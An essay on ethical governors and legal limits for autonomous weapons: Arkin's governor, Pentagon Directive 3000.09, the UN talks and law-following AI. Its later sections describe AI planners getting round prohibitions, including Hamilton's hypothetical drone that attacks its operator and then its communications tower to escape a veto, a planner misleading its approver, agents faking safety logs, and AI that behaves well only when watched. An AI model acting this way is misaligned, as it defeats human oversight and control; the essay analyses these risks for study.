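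In this example the rule's logical form is stricter than its description. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the logical form forbids attacks on anything near it. How much stricter it is depends on the distance a programmer chose for "proximity".

A constraint can also be an obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor keeps the law of war in long-term memory, which changes rarely and only with two people's permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

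### From a proposed attack to a permission

When the planner proposes a lethal action, the governor works through these steps.

1. The evidence generator turns sensor data, mission data and the proposed action into statements such as "target is within the kill zone". It posts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the system recomputes in every cycle.
2. The constraint marshaller fetches all the active constraints from both memories.
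3. The constraint interpreter, a small logic program, compares the constraints with the evidence. It checks the prohibitions first and then the obligations.
4. If the action passes, the collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release point that would cause acceptable harm.
5. The lethality permitter, which sits between the planner and the actuators, lets the attack through or removes the lethal part. After a refusal the robot resumes its mission, and the planner learns which constraint was responsible.

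If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, the interpreter's test is

permission = NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR … OR Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR … OR Oₙ).

The governor's algorithm permits lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

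The rules cannot deadlock, because holding fire satisfies every prohibition and a prohibition always outranks an obligation. The governor blocks fire if nobody has loaded an obligation, but missing information can disable a prohibition. If a hospital is missing from the map, for example, the statement "target is near a hospital" never reaches the blackboard, and the corresponding prohibition has no effect.

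The governor's requirement that an attack be obligatory is stricter than the law, which requires only that it be permissible. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain that the requirement makes people state in advance which targets they want attacked, so that responsibility is easier to trace. However, none of the four sample rules of engagement given earlier imposes an obligation to attack, so someone would have to rewrite a commander's permissions as obligations. In practice, such an obligation only permits an attack, because the governor checks only attacks that the planner has proposed.

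### The cemetery and the convoy

The team described two simulations in detail. Both use the drone from the convoy case, armed with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The planner follows a script that proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies.

In the first simulation, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan based the scene on a September 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban at a funeral. The evidence generator posts four statements: the target is a gathering of troops, the drone has identified it, it is inside the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. Because the target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark, the cultural-property prohibition applies. The governor suppresses the attack and sends the planner the reason.

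The second simulation is the convoy case, with the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi close by. At the outset, the obligation to engage convoys applies and no prohibition does. The governor then determines how much harm to civilians is acceptable, using a table that relates collateral damage to military necessity. Military necessity is the importance of destroying the target, rated from 1 to 5.

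| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 5 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The convoy has a necessity of 2, so the governor may accept only low collateral damage. It begins with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb. In the simulation, this bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and may kill civilians within 2,000 feet. The governor tries each release point from which the bomb would destroy the target, rejects those that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and keeps the one that causes the least harm. A bomb released there would spare both buildings but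 might kill someone in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

The search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so the governor never compares the bomb with the Hellfires. In the simulation, each missile has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and endangers civilians only within 20 feet. If the shots are independent, four missiles have about a 59 per cent chance of destroying it (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the principle of precautions requires attackers to consider less harmful means, and the algorithm tests these only after rejecting the bomb. The search varies the weapon and release point but not the time of attack, so it can't find the option of waiting.

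The rules also protect the cemetery and the hospital differently. A target near the cemetery is off limits altogether, while a target near the hospital may be attacked if the bomb spares the building. The difference comes from how the programmers wrote the two rules, and a reviewer would have to read the logical forms to notice it.

The table comes closer to the legal test of proportionality than the definition quoted earlier from Arkin and colleagues, because it compares civilian harm with military value. But people do most of the weighing in advance. They decide what counts as "low" or "high", fill in the cells, and assign the target's necessity, as Arkin acknowledges in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*. The table sets no upper limit on civilian harm at level 5, whereas the law prohibits excessive harm however important the target is.

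These simulations show that the logic runs as intended on cases its designers chose, but they don't provide an error rate. The weapon statistics and the damage table are hypothetical, and the team states as a major assumption that a robot will be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in the confusion of battle and estimate its own certainty. In both scenarios the drone had identified everything correctly before the governor started, and most of the difficulty in a real attack would come before that point.

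### The responsibility advisor

The governor has a companion program, the responsibility advisor, for the people who use the weapon. Arkin and colleagues designed it partly to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous robot. They reply that people can explicitly accept responsibility at each step before the robot leaves on a mission.

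The advisor first checks that the operator has authority for the mission and when the operator last trained. The operator then selects a mission from a list that a commander has approved. Next, the advisor displays each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation separately. The advisor does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor sends the constraints to the governor.

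During the mission, the advisor also handles overrides. The design combines the governor's decision with the operator's by an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = governor's permission XOR override.

An operator can override the governor's decision in either direction. The operator can stop a permitted attack at once, but to force a prohibited one, they must acknowledge each violated constraint and obtain a second person's authorisation. The system reports this second kind of override to military lawyers and international authorities.

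Taken literally, the formula can turn an operator's order to hold fire into permission to fire. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop it. A bus then enters the blast area, and the governor switches to refusing the attack. If the override is still on, the formula now permits the attack. The extra steps required to force an attack might prevent this, but a safer design would record whether the operator wants to fire or hold fire.

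Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave out the override that forces an attack, because the system could then err only on the side of not firing. This is true of the operator's errors, but the governor could still allow an attack that it should have blocked.

In their small test of the advisor, one experimenter played a new user and prepared two missions. One was the cemetery case, and the other was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. They left it to later experiments to find out whether such warnings change what operators do.

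### Learning and the governor

Like a shield or a safety filter, the governor could in principle check a learned planner as easily as a scripted one.

Arkin nevertheless kept machine learning out of the military design because, he told Weng, the team feared a robot might start to generalise its targets in the field. Arkin and colleagues also exclude learning robots from their argument about responsibility. They hold that the people who designed, deployed and commanded a robot remain responsible because they controlled its beliefs, which others can inspect. With a learned planner, an investigator could read the governor's constraints but not the policy that chose the target.

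The test was also easy because the scripted planner never adapted to a refusal. In the full design, the planner receives information about which constraint blocked its plan so that it can make a new one. This helps when the plan needs a better release point, but a learned planner could use the same information to find positions where the encoded rule no longer applies even though the danger remains.

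Arkin designed the governor as one part of a larger architecture, which also puts ethical constraints inside each of the planner's behaviours so that a forbidden attack should seldom reach the governor. Another component, the ethical adaptor, imitates guilt. If an attack causes more damage than the system predicted, the adaptor makes the system less likely to fire again in similar circumstances, and eventually the system stops engaging targets at all. The adaptor acts only after the harm has happened, but it gives the system some protection against bad damage estimates.

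### Objections to the design

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the comparison with a steam engine's governor is misleading. An engine's owner wants the governor to work, but a robot's designers and operators have conflicting interests, because a rule that protects the other side may keep them from winning. Matthias thinks this conflict makes effective control impossible.

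In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin answers that armed forces have their own reasons to obey the law. Violations can bring war crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and turn local people against them. These incentives are why armies train soldiers in the law. But they are weakest when a violation would be hard to detect or a battle is going badly, so they don't remove the conflict that Matthias describes.

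Matthias also doubts that rules of engagement are consistent enough to program. Speaking to Reisener and Lehr (2012) in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he cites rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin reproduces in a book on the governor. One protects civilians and civilian objects, but another makes enemy aircraft in enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias reads as covering airliners. The governor handles this conflict better than Matthias allows, because prohibitions always take precedence. It would block an attack on the airliner, provided that the classifier had labelled it as civilian.

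Matthias's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Because the military writes the rules of engagement and controls the code, he wants independent third parties to design such modules and the public to be able to read them. He also argues that morality needs room for dissent, and points to soldiers who refused orders under the Third Reich and during the Arab Spring.

Arkin and colleagues agree that a robot should refuse an unethical order. But the governor can refuse only an order that breaks a constraint someone has loaded. A government planning an atrocity could leave out that constraint more easily than it could remove a soldier's conscience.

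Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects that the governor treats ethics as a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on intention, legitimacy and justice, and Sparrow doubts that a computer could track those concepts without human-level intelligence. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, replies that a robot needs only what he calls bounded morality, which covers the narrow situations its designers built it for, rather than all of a person's moral faculties.

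This reply narrows the disagreement considerably, because Sparrow accepts that robots may reliably identify military targets in air-to-air combat, anti-submarine warfare or attacks on air defences, where civilians are few and the targets are distinctive machines. He still sees a serious problem in recognising an enemy that can no longer fight, such as a ship so badly holed that it needs its whole crew to stay afloat. Arkin's choice of missions is less convincing. Arkin (2015) suggests room clearing and countering snipers, though only in wars between states. Sparrow thinks that, for the foreseeable future, robots are least likely to comply with the law when fighting infantry in cities.

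Sparrow also rejects the human soldier as the standard. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that does not excuse someone who negligently kills two. He argues that Arkin's comparison is persuasive only to people who judge a weapon by the number of civilian deaths. Arkin responds that the present level of civilian deaths is unacceptable and that there is also a moral case against refusing a technology that could reduce it. Sparrow further objects that delegating the decision to kill fails to respect the enemy's humanity, which would apply even to a perfect governor.

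Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots and says that misunderstandings about the limits of AI stand in the way of a ban. Arkin answers such critics that saying a machine cannot be built does not make that true, and that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier. His answer leaves open the possibility of such a machine but provides no evidence that anyone has built one. He calls the work "baby-steps", does not claim to have a solution ready for the field, and supports a moratorium on deployment until researchers know whether such weapons can save civilian lives.

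### What became of the project

The US Army Research Office funded the governor with a three-year grant of $300,000, after a 2006 proposal from Arkin. According to Communications of the ACM, this was far less than Arkin's earlier defence grants, and the Defense Department gave little or no feedback on the results. The project ended around 2010, and Arkin told Weng that he had never intended the prototype for field use.

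Arkin's group then adapted the governor for health care. Early Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, and the loss of expression strains relations with caregivers. The adapted governor runs on a small robot that steps in when, for instance, a patient and caregiver begin to shout at each other. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the Geneva Conventions.

Other researchers developed related modules for military vehicles. In a chapter published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on underwater vehicles that check a mission against ethical constraints as they carry it out and avoid forbidden regions while they search. He thought battlefield use of such technology was probably "a decade or two away".

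In newer work with Lockheed Martin, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Arkin and colleagues have turned from blocking attacks during a mission to scoring weapons before deployment. A score of 0 means that a proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the minimum a military lawyer would require. Scores above 1 show how far the weapon exceeds that minimum. They again use the convoy beside the hospital as the test case, but now plan to simulate many variants of it.

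## The case that judgements about force must stay with people

Arkin's governor leaves legal judgements to software once people have loaded the rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, thinks people must make these judgements. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes its plea that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". Human rights groups, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and many lawyers agree.

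Supporters of this view often make three arguments without distinguishing them, although the arguments have different consequences. If the problem is that legal rules must be evaluated in context, which machines do badly, then better machines would reduce it. If the law gives people the duty to judge, better machines would not remove that duty, but a person might be able to fulfil it in advance. If being killed on a machine's decision offends human dignity, even a perfect machine should not kill people, although it could still destroy an unoccupied radar.

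### Rules that need evaluation in context

Proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, but the law gives no figure for it. Sharkey has long argued that a robot cannot compute what is excessive, because there is no agreed scale for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Arkin's damage table avoids this problem by having people do the weighing before the mission, but the right answer can change while the drone is in the air. A convoy taking ammunition to a battle matters less once the battle is over, and a drone still using the pre-mission rating would allow more civilian harm than the convoy now justifies.

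Distinction also depends on context. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot understand subtle clues to people's intentions. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouched beside a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

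Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and draws on a mistake he made there. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but the fire went to the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

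The story is awkward evidence for human judgement, since an experienced leader with good information still got it wrong. Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting the machine decide. He also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, which leaves much of air combat outside his argument.

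Ramos says that in ground combat AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement, because it compares pixels with learned patterns and has no understanding. This claim about how the software works would be more persuasive with error rates for soldiers and machines looking at the same scenes. Any argument from what machines cannot do also gets weaker as they improve.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law exists to protect civilians, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers complies with it better. That comparison is sensible for distinction but works less well for proportionality, because the law judges an attack by the harm that the attacker could expect beforehand. If a commander checks a building carefully and has no reason to think anyone is inside, the attack may be lawful even if it kills ten civilians in a hidden cellar. A commander who expects ten civilian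 deaths for a trivial gain breaks the law even if the building turns out to be empty. Judging these attacks by the number of deaths would get both cases wrong, so someone has to decide whose expectation matters when a machine picks the target.

### Duties that fall on persons

The Additional Protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Red Cross and its allies conclude that a person must make the legal judgement about each attack and know enough about the target and its surroundings to do so.

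The US government also holds that the law of war binds persons, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its manual on the law of war adds that a weapon cannot have obligations. On its view, the weapon doesn't need to make a legal judgement, because the commander makes it when deciding to use the weapon, considering how it is likely to behave. Whether a later calculation happens in a headquarters or in a missile's nose makes no legal difference. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

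I think the disagreement is therefore about how far ahead, and how generally, a person may judge.

A commander who fires a homing missile at a tank column has seen the column and the road it is on. A commander who sends a drone to search a district for ten hours has approved a type of attack, but has not seen any of the targets or who will be near them. The second commander still makes a judgement, but it covers many more circumstances that nobody could foresee.

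Human Rights Watch argues that it would be difficult to hold operators or developers accountable for what autonomous weapons do, because the weapons are opaque and unpredictable. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of an AI-assisted mistake would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That test can work for an opaque system if the system has a good record and commanders know it. A newly trained planner may have no such record, and a commander could honestly say that nobody predicted what it did.

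Putting a person in the chain is not enough either. Retired General Michael Kurilla said that US Central Command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target, including the time to check what else is nearby. Sharkey's conditions for human control require more than an approval button. The person must understand the situation, have time to deliberate about the particular target, and be able to stop the attack.

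### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine that kills people treats them as objects, because nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. Ramos similarly complains that computers strip people of their distinguishing features. Sparrow's objection about respect for the enemy, described earlier, is of the same kind.

Critics answer that war has never offered much dignity of this kind. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the individuals there, and a soldier who kills in a rage may show more contempt than any machine could. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, refusing to use them because of how the decision to kill is made would also mean more civilian deaths.

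A defender can reply that somebody chose the artillery's target, but that returns to the question of who must judge, and how specifically. The dignity argument is also hard to apply to crewed vehicles. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict others. A tank is an object, but its crew would still die on a machine's decision. The distinction between people and objects is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes.

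### Limits that a module could enforce

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that after the November 2026 talks the Red Cross again called for a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed that the restrictions limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and that people be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. It has also suggested allowing such weapons only where no civilians are present.

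A bounding module could enforce most of this without applying the law itself. For the convoy drone, the commander might set these limits:

| Limit | Example | What the module needs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | military vehicles, never people on foot | the classifier's label |
| Area | inside the marked kill zone | the target's coordinates and a map |
| Duration | 14:00 to 14:30 | a clock |
| Number of engagements | at most two | a counter |
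| Intervention | hold fire on the operator's order or if the link fails | a working radio link |

Let c be the target's label, p its position, t the time and n the number of attacks so far. The test is then

permission = (c is in C) AND (p is in A) AND (t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁) AND (n < N) AND (link working, no stop order),

where C is the list of permitted types, A the area, t₀ and t₁ the start and end times, and N the maximum number of attacks. Apart from the label, the module needs only measurements and a short record of what has already happened. It doesn't have to estimate the convoy's military value or decide what counts as excessive. Two engineers given the same limits and the same measurements should get the same answer, which is not true of two lawyers asked about proportionality.

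These limits also reduce the harm from mistakes that the module can't detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone meets 20 civilian vehicles an hour and its classifier mistakes one in 200 for a military vehicle. If it attacked every vehicle it misidentified, a ten-hour patrol would produce one wrongful attack on average (20 × 10 ÷ 200), and a half-hour patrol would produce 0.05. If the classifier failed completely, the counter would still stop the drone after two attacks.

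But an attack inside the limits can still be unlawful. If a school bus enters the kill zone at 14:10 and the classifier labels it a troop carrier, the attack passes every test. The time and area limits are meant to make this less likely by keeping the attack close to the situation the commander examined, so they work only if the commander did examine it. A 30-minute limit does little good in a busy town, while a much longer one may be harmless over open sea.

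If ten drones may each make two attacks, together they may make twenty, so a limit on the whole operation requires a shared counter. An enemy can jam the radio link, and a drone that holds fire whenever this happens is easy to disable. An operator also needs enough warning to intervene, and a stop button is mostly useless if the weapon fires a second after the planner proposes an attack. The module could delay each weapon release, which is easy to check but gives the target time to move.

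Whether the Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons would cover learned planners depends on what "unpredictable" means. Nobody can predict every choice such a planner will make, but a module can make some of its effects predictable, such as where, when and how often it attacks. If that is enough, an opaque planner behind strict limits might be acceptable. If users must also be able to predict which objects within those limits it will attack, and why, such a module would not help much. The Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable, which suggests the stricter reading.

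### Vestner's proposal

Somebody has to set these limits for each operation, and armed forces already have a way to do so in their rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2024) proposes using these rules to regulate military AI. International law has no specific guidance on the subject, and Vestner, who heads the security and law department at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that rules of engagement can fill the gap because they are concrete and cover whole operations, yet remain flexible. He thinks they would be particularly useful for governing how people and machines work together and how people control AI systems.

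A rule of this sort might authorise autonomous attacks on air-defence radars in a named area until midnight and require an operator's approval for anything else. A module could load it almost directly. If the rules did not cover autonomous attack, Cole and colleagues' scheme would forbid it, while the US standing rules would probably allow it.

Governments could adopt the proposal without waiting for a treaty. But a government can loosen its own rules of engagement as easily as it tightened them, usually in secret. The proposal also relies on leaders who value such rules. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has complained of "stupid rules of engagement" intended to reduce civilian harm. The law of armed conflict would still set a minimum, but it doesn't specifically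 limit how long or how widely an autonomous weapon may search.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy already includes much looser versions of some of the limits that the Red Cross wants. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

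The directive's glossary does not define that phrase. The Congressional Research Service (CRS)'s *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that fits every case. A later CRS note (2026) explains that the requirement is for broader human involvement in decisions about the weapon's use, not manual control of it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. That is stricter than the directive's wording, which treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

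Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. A module could enforce this requirement once someone had supplied the time and area limits, which the directive leaves to those planning the operation.

The directive also distinguishes selecting a target from describing one. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Arkin's convoy drone, which may attack any suitable convoy it finds in the kill zone, would therefore be autonomous.

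Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This requirement could matter a great deal for planners that engineers keep retraining.

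Breaking Defense (2023) found that the directive's 2023 revision clarified the review process without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Both assessments seem fair, because the directive sets out a demanding procedure but the officials who run it decide how much human judgement is appropriate.

### The January 2026 memorandum and after

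Human Rights Watch wrote in 2026 that the Pentagon's AI memorandum of 9 January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The public text doesn't support this. It neither mentions nor cancels Directive 3000.09 or the phrase about human judgement (Department of War, 2026). CNN reported in May that the directive was still in effect.

The memorandum could still weaken the directive, however. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive the senior review it requires. The memorandum also orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with its aims and to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. The demand for those terms is at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Hegseth writes in the memorandum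 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

It also calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If one of these models served as a weapon's planner, replacing it every month would be hard to reconcile with the directive's requirements for testing after each change and a new review after a substantial one.

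The directive itself may change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable and controllable, but doesn't repeat the phrase about human judgement. In a letter to Hegseth responding to the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would offset them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remained the latest public text.

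Military doctrine has moved towards less direct human control. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges that this raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine concerns future systems and the assurance describes present practice, but the assurance doesn't bind anyone later.

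Congress could make the requirement harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive it. But the phrase would be as flexible in a statute as it is in the directive, and although the committee approved the draft in June, the final act may not include the wording.

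### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year.

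The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. Anews reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the commitment. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

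Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution, approved in October by a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The General Assembly votes by majority, so a few military powers could not stop it from starting its own talks, but any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined.

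## The case that the planner itself must follow the rules

Treaties, directives and bounding modules restrict a planner from outside. Another view is that these restrictions are only a backup, and that developers must train the planner itself to respect the law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on this idea for all kinds of AI systems. They call legal compliance a "lower bound" on good behaviour, to which developers would add other safeguards.

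### Gaps in a list of prohibitions

A list of prohibitions covers only the harms its writer thought of. This matters little if the person following the list shares its purpose. An officer ordered not to bomb a hospital would not normally destroy the only bridge to it, even if the orders never mentioned bridges. A planner that has learned a different aim has no such reason to spare the bridge.

Suppose training rewarded the convoy drone's planner only for stopping the convoy, and the module forbids attacks that would damage the hospital. The planner gives a score of 10 to bombing the convoy where it stands, 9 to destroying a bridge that the hospital's ambulances also need, and 6 to waiting until the convoy has driven clear of the hospital. The module blocks the first plan, so the planner proposes destroying the bridge. If the designers forbid that too, the planner proposes the plan it ranks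 next. Each new rule removes an option without changing how the planner ranks the rest.

Better planning makes gaps in the list more dangerous. Suppose one possible plan in 1,000 does serious harm that the list doesn't cover. A planner that picked plans at random would choose such a plan about once in 1,000 missions. A planner that compares 10,000 plans will almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.99995), and will choose it if it scores highest.

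However, a planner tends to choose a harmful plan only if that plan scores well. For example, it has no tendency to bomb a school missing from the list unless doing so helps with something that training rewarded.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests AI agents in 40 scenarios that set a performance target against a legal, ethical or safety constraint. Some of the automatic checks have loopholes. One kind, for example, looks for a safety log but doesn't verify that its data are authentic, so an agent could pass by inventing them.

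### Hamilton's drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave the best-known illustration at a conference in Britain in 2023. It was a thought experiment, and no test took place.

In PolitiFact's account, a drone must find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator gives the final go or no-go. Training has reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacks the operator when told "no-go." After the trainers teach it not to kill the operator, it instead destroys the communication tower the operator uses.

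Hamilton first presented this as a simulation. After the story spread, he said he had misspoken and that the scenario was a hypothetical one from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said in a statement carried by Gizmodo Australia, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation took place, according to The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023).

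The story therefore illustrates the argument but isn't evidence of how drones behave. When the trainers forbid one way of avoiding the operator's veto, the drone finds another because its goal hasn't changed.

The story also assumes that the drone may fire when it hears nothing from its operator. If a module at the weapon release instead required a "go" for every target, a drone that killed its operator could never fire again. The story is therefore a good warning about rules that permit whatever they don't forbid, but a weaker one about rules that require explicit permission. Even the stricter rules have gaps, however, since a planner could get the operator's approval by describing a target misleadingly.

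Rule-writers can also try to close gaps by making each rule broader. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a way to automate this. A language model generates a situation that tests a rule, then uses the resulting yes-or-no question to amend the rule to cover more cases. A ban on damaging hospitals might become a ban on cutting people off from medical care, which would protect the bridge. But a module could enforce the broader rule only if it had information that ambulances used the bridge and could determine whether they had another route.

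### Training, legal reasoning and law-following AI

The simplest proposal is to include the rules in training. People or another AI system grade a language model's outputs against written principles, and training adjusts the model towards better grades. For a dogfighting policy, the designers add penalties to the reward, but the simulator applies them only to violations that someone programmed it to detect, so the penalties can have the same gaps as a list of prohibitions. The developer would have to show that the planner obeys the rules in situations that training did not cover, including those where a violation would give the planner an advantage.

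Another proposal is for the planner to reason about the law before it acts. Kolt and colleagues describe systems that can already look up written principles and deliberate over them, and they suggest borrowing lawyers' methods, such as comparing a new case with decided ones. A planner like Fury, which works in language, might compare the bridge with earlier decisions about targets that soldiers and civilians share. A policy that turns sensor readings directly into steering commands can't do this. The developer of a language-based planner would have to show that its legal conclusions are correct and that they determine what it does.

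The most ambitious version of this case is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever doing so serves the user and is worth the risk. A henchman may still obey most laws most of the time, because getting caught would harm its user.

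O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can aim for AI systems that obey the law in general, because AI systems can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, much as Arkin's team did for the governor. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea of law-following AI to the law of agency, under which a human agent has a duty to obey the law whatever the employer wants.

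Unlike the governor, such an agent could in principle refuse an unlawful order even if nobody had loaded a constraint against it. But a government that wanted an obedient planner could train it to carry out such orders. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting, such as government, to first show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the agent must do so "even when instructed not to".

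This would be hard to demonstrate because a henchman would also behave well in any test where it expected to be caught. The evidence would have to include cases where breaking the law would help the user and seem likely to go unnoticed.

Applying the proposal to combat also takes it beyond its original scope. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on work done through a computer, not on robots, and give priority to core criminal, constitutional and tort law. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, but according to the Pentagon's manual, a weapon cannot have obligations. They would let an agent run some legal risk, and nobody has settled how much would be acceptable before a missile launch. A planner that had learned only the law would still need each mission's rules of engagement as instructions.

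### What language models know about the rules

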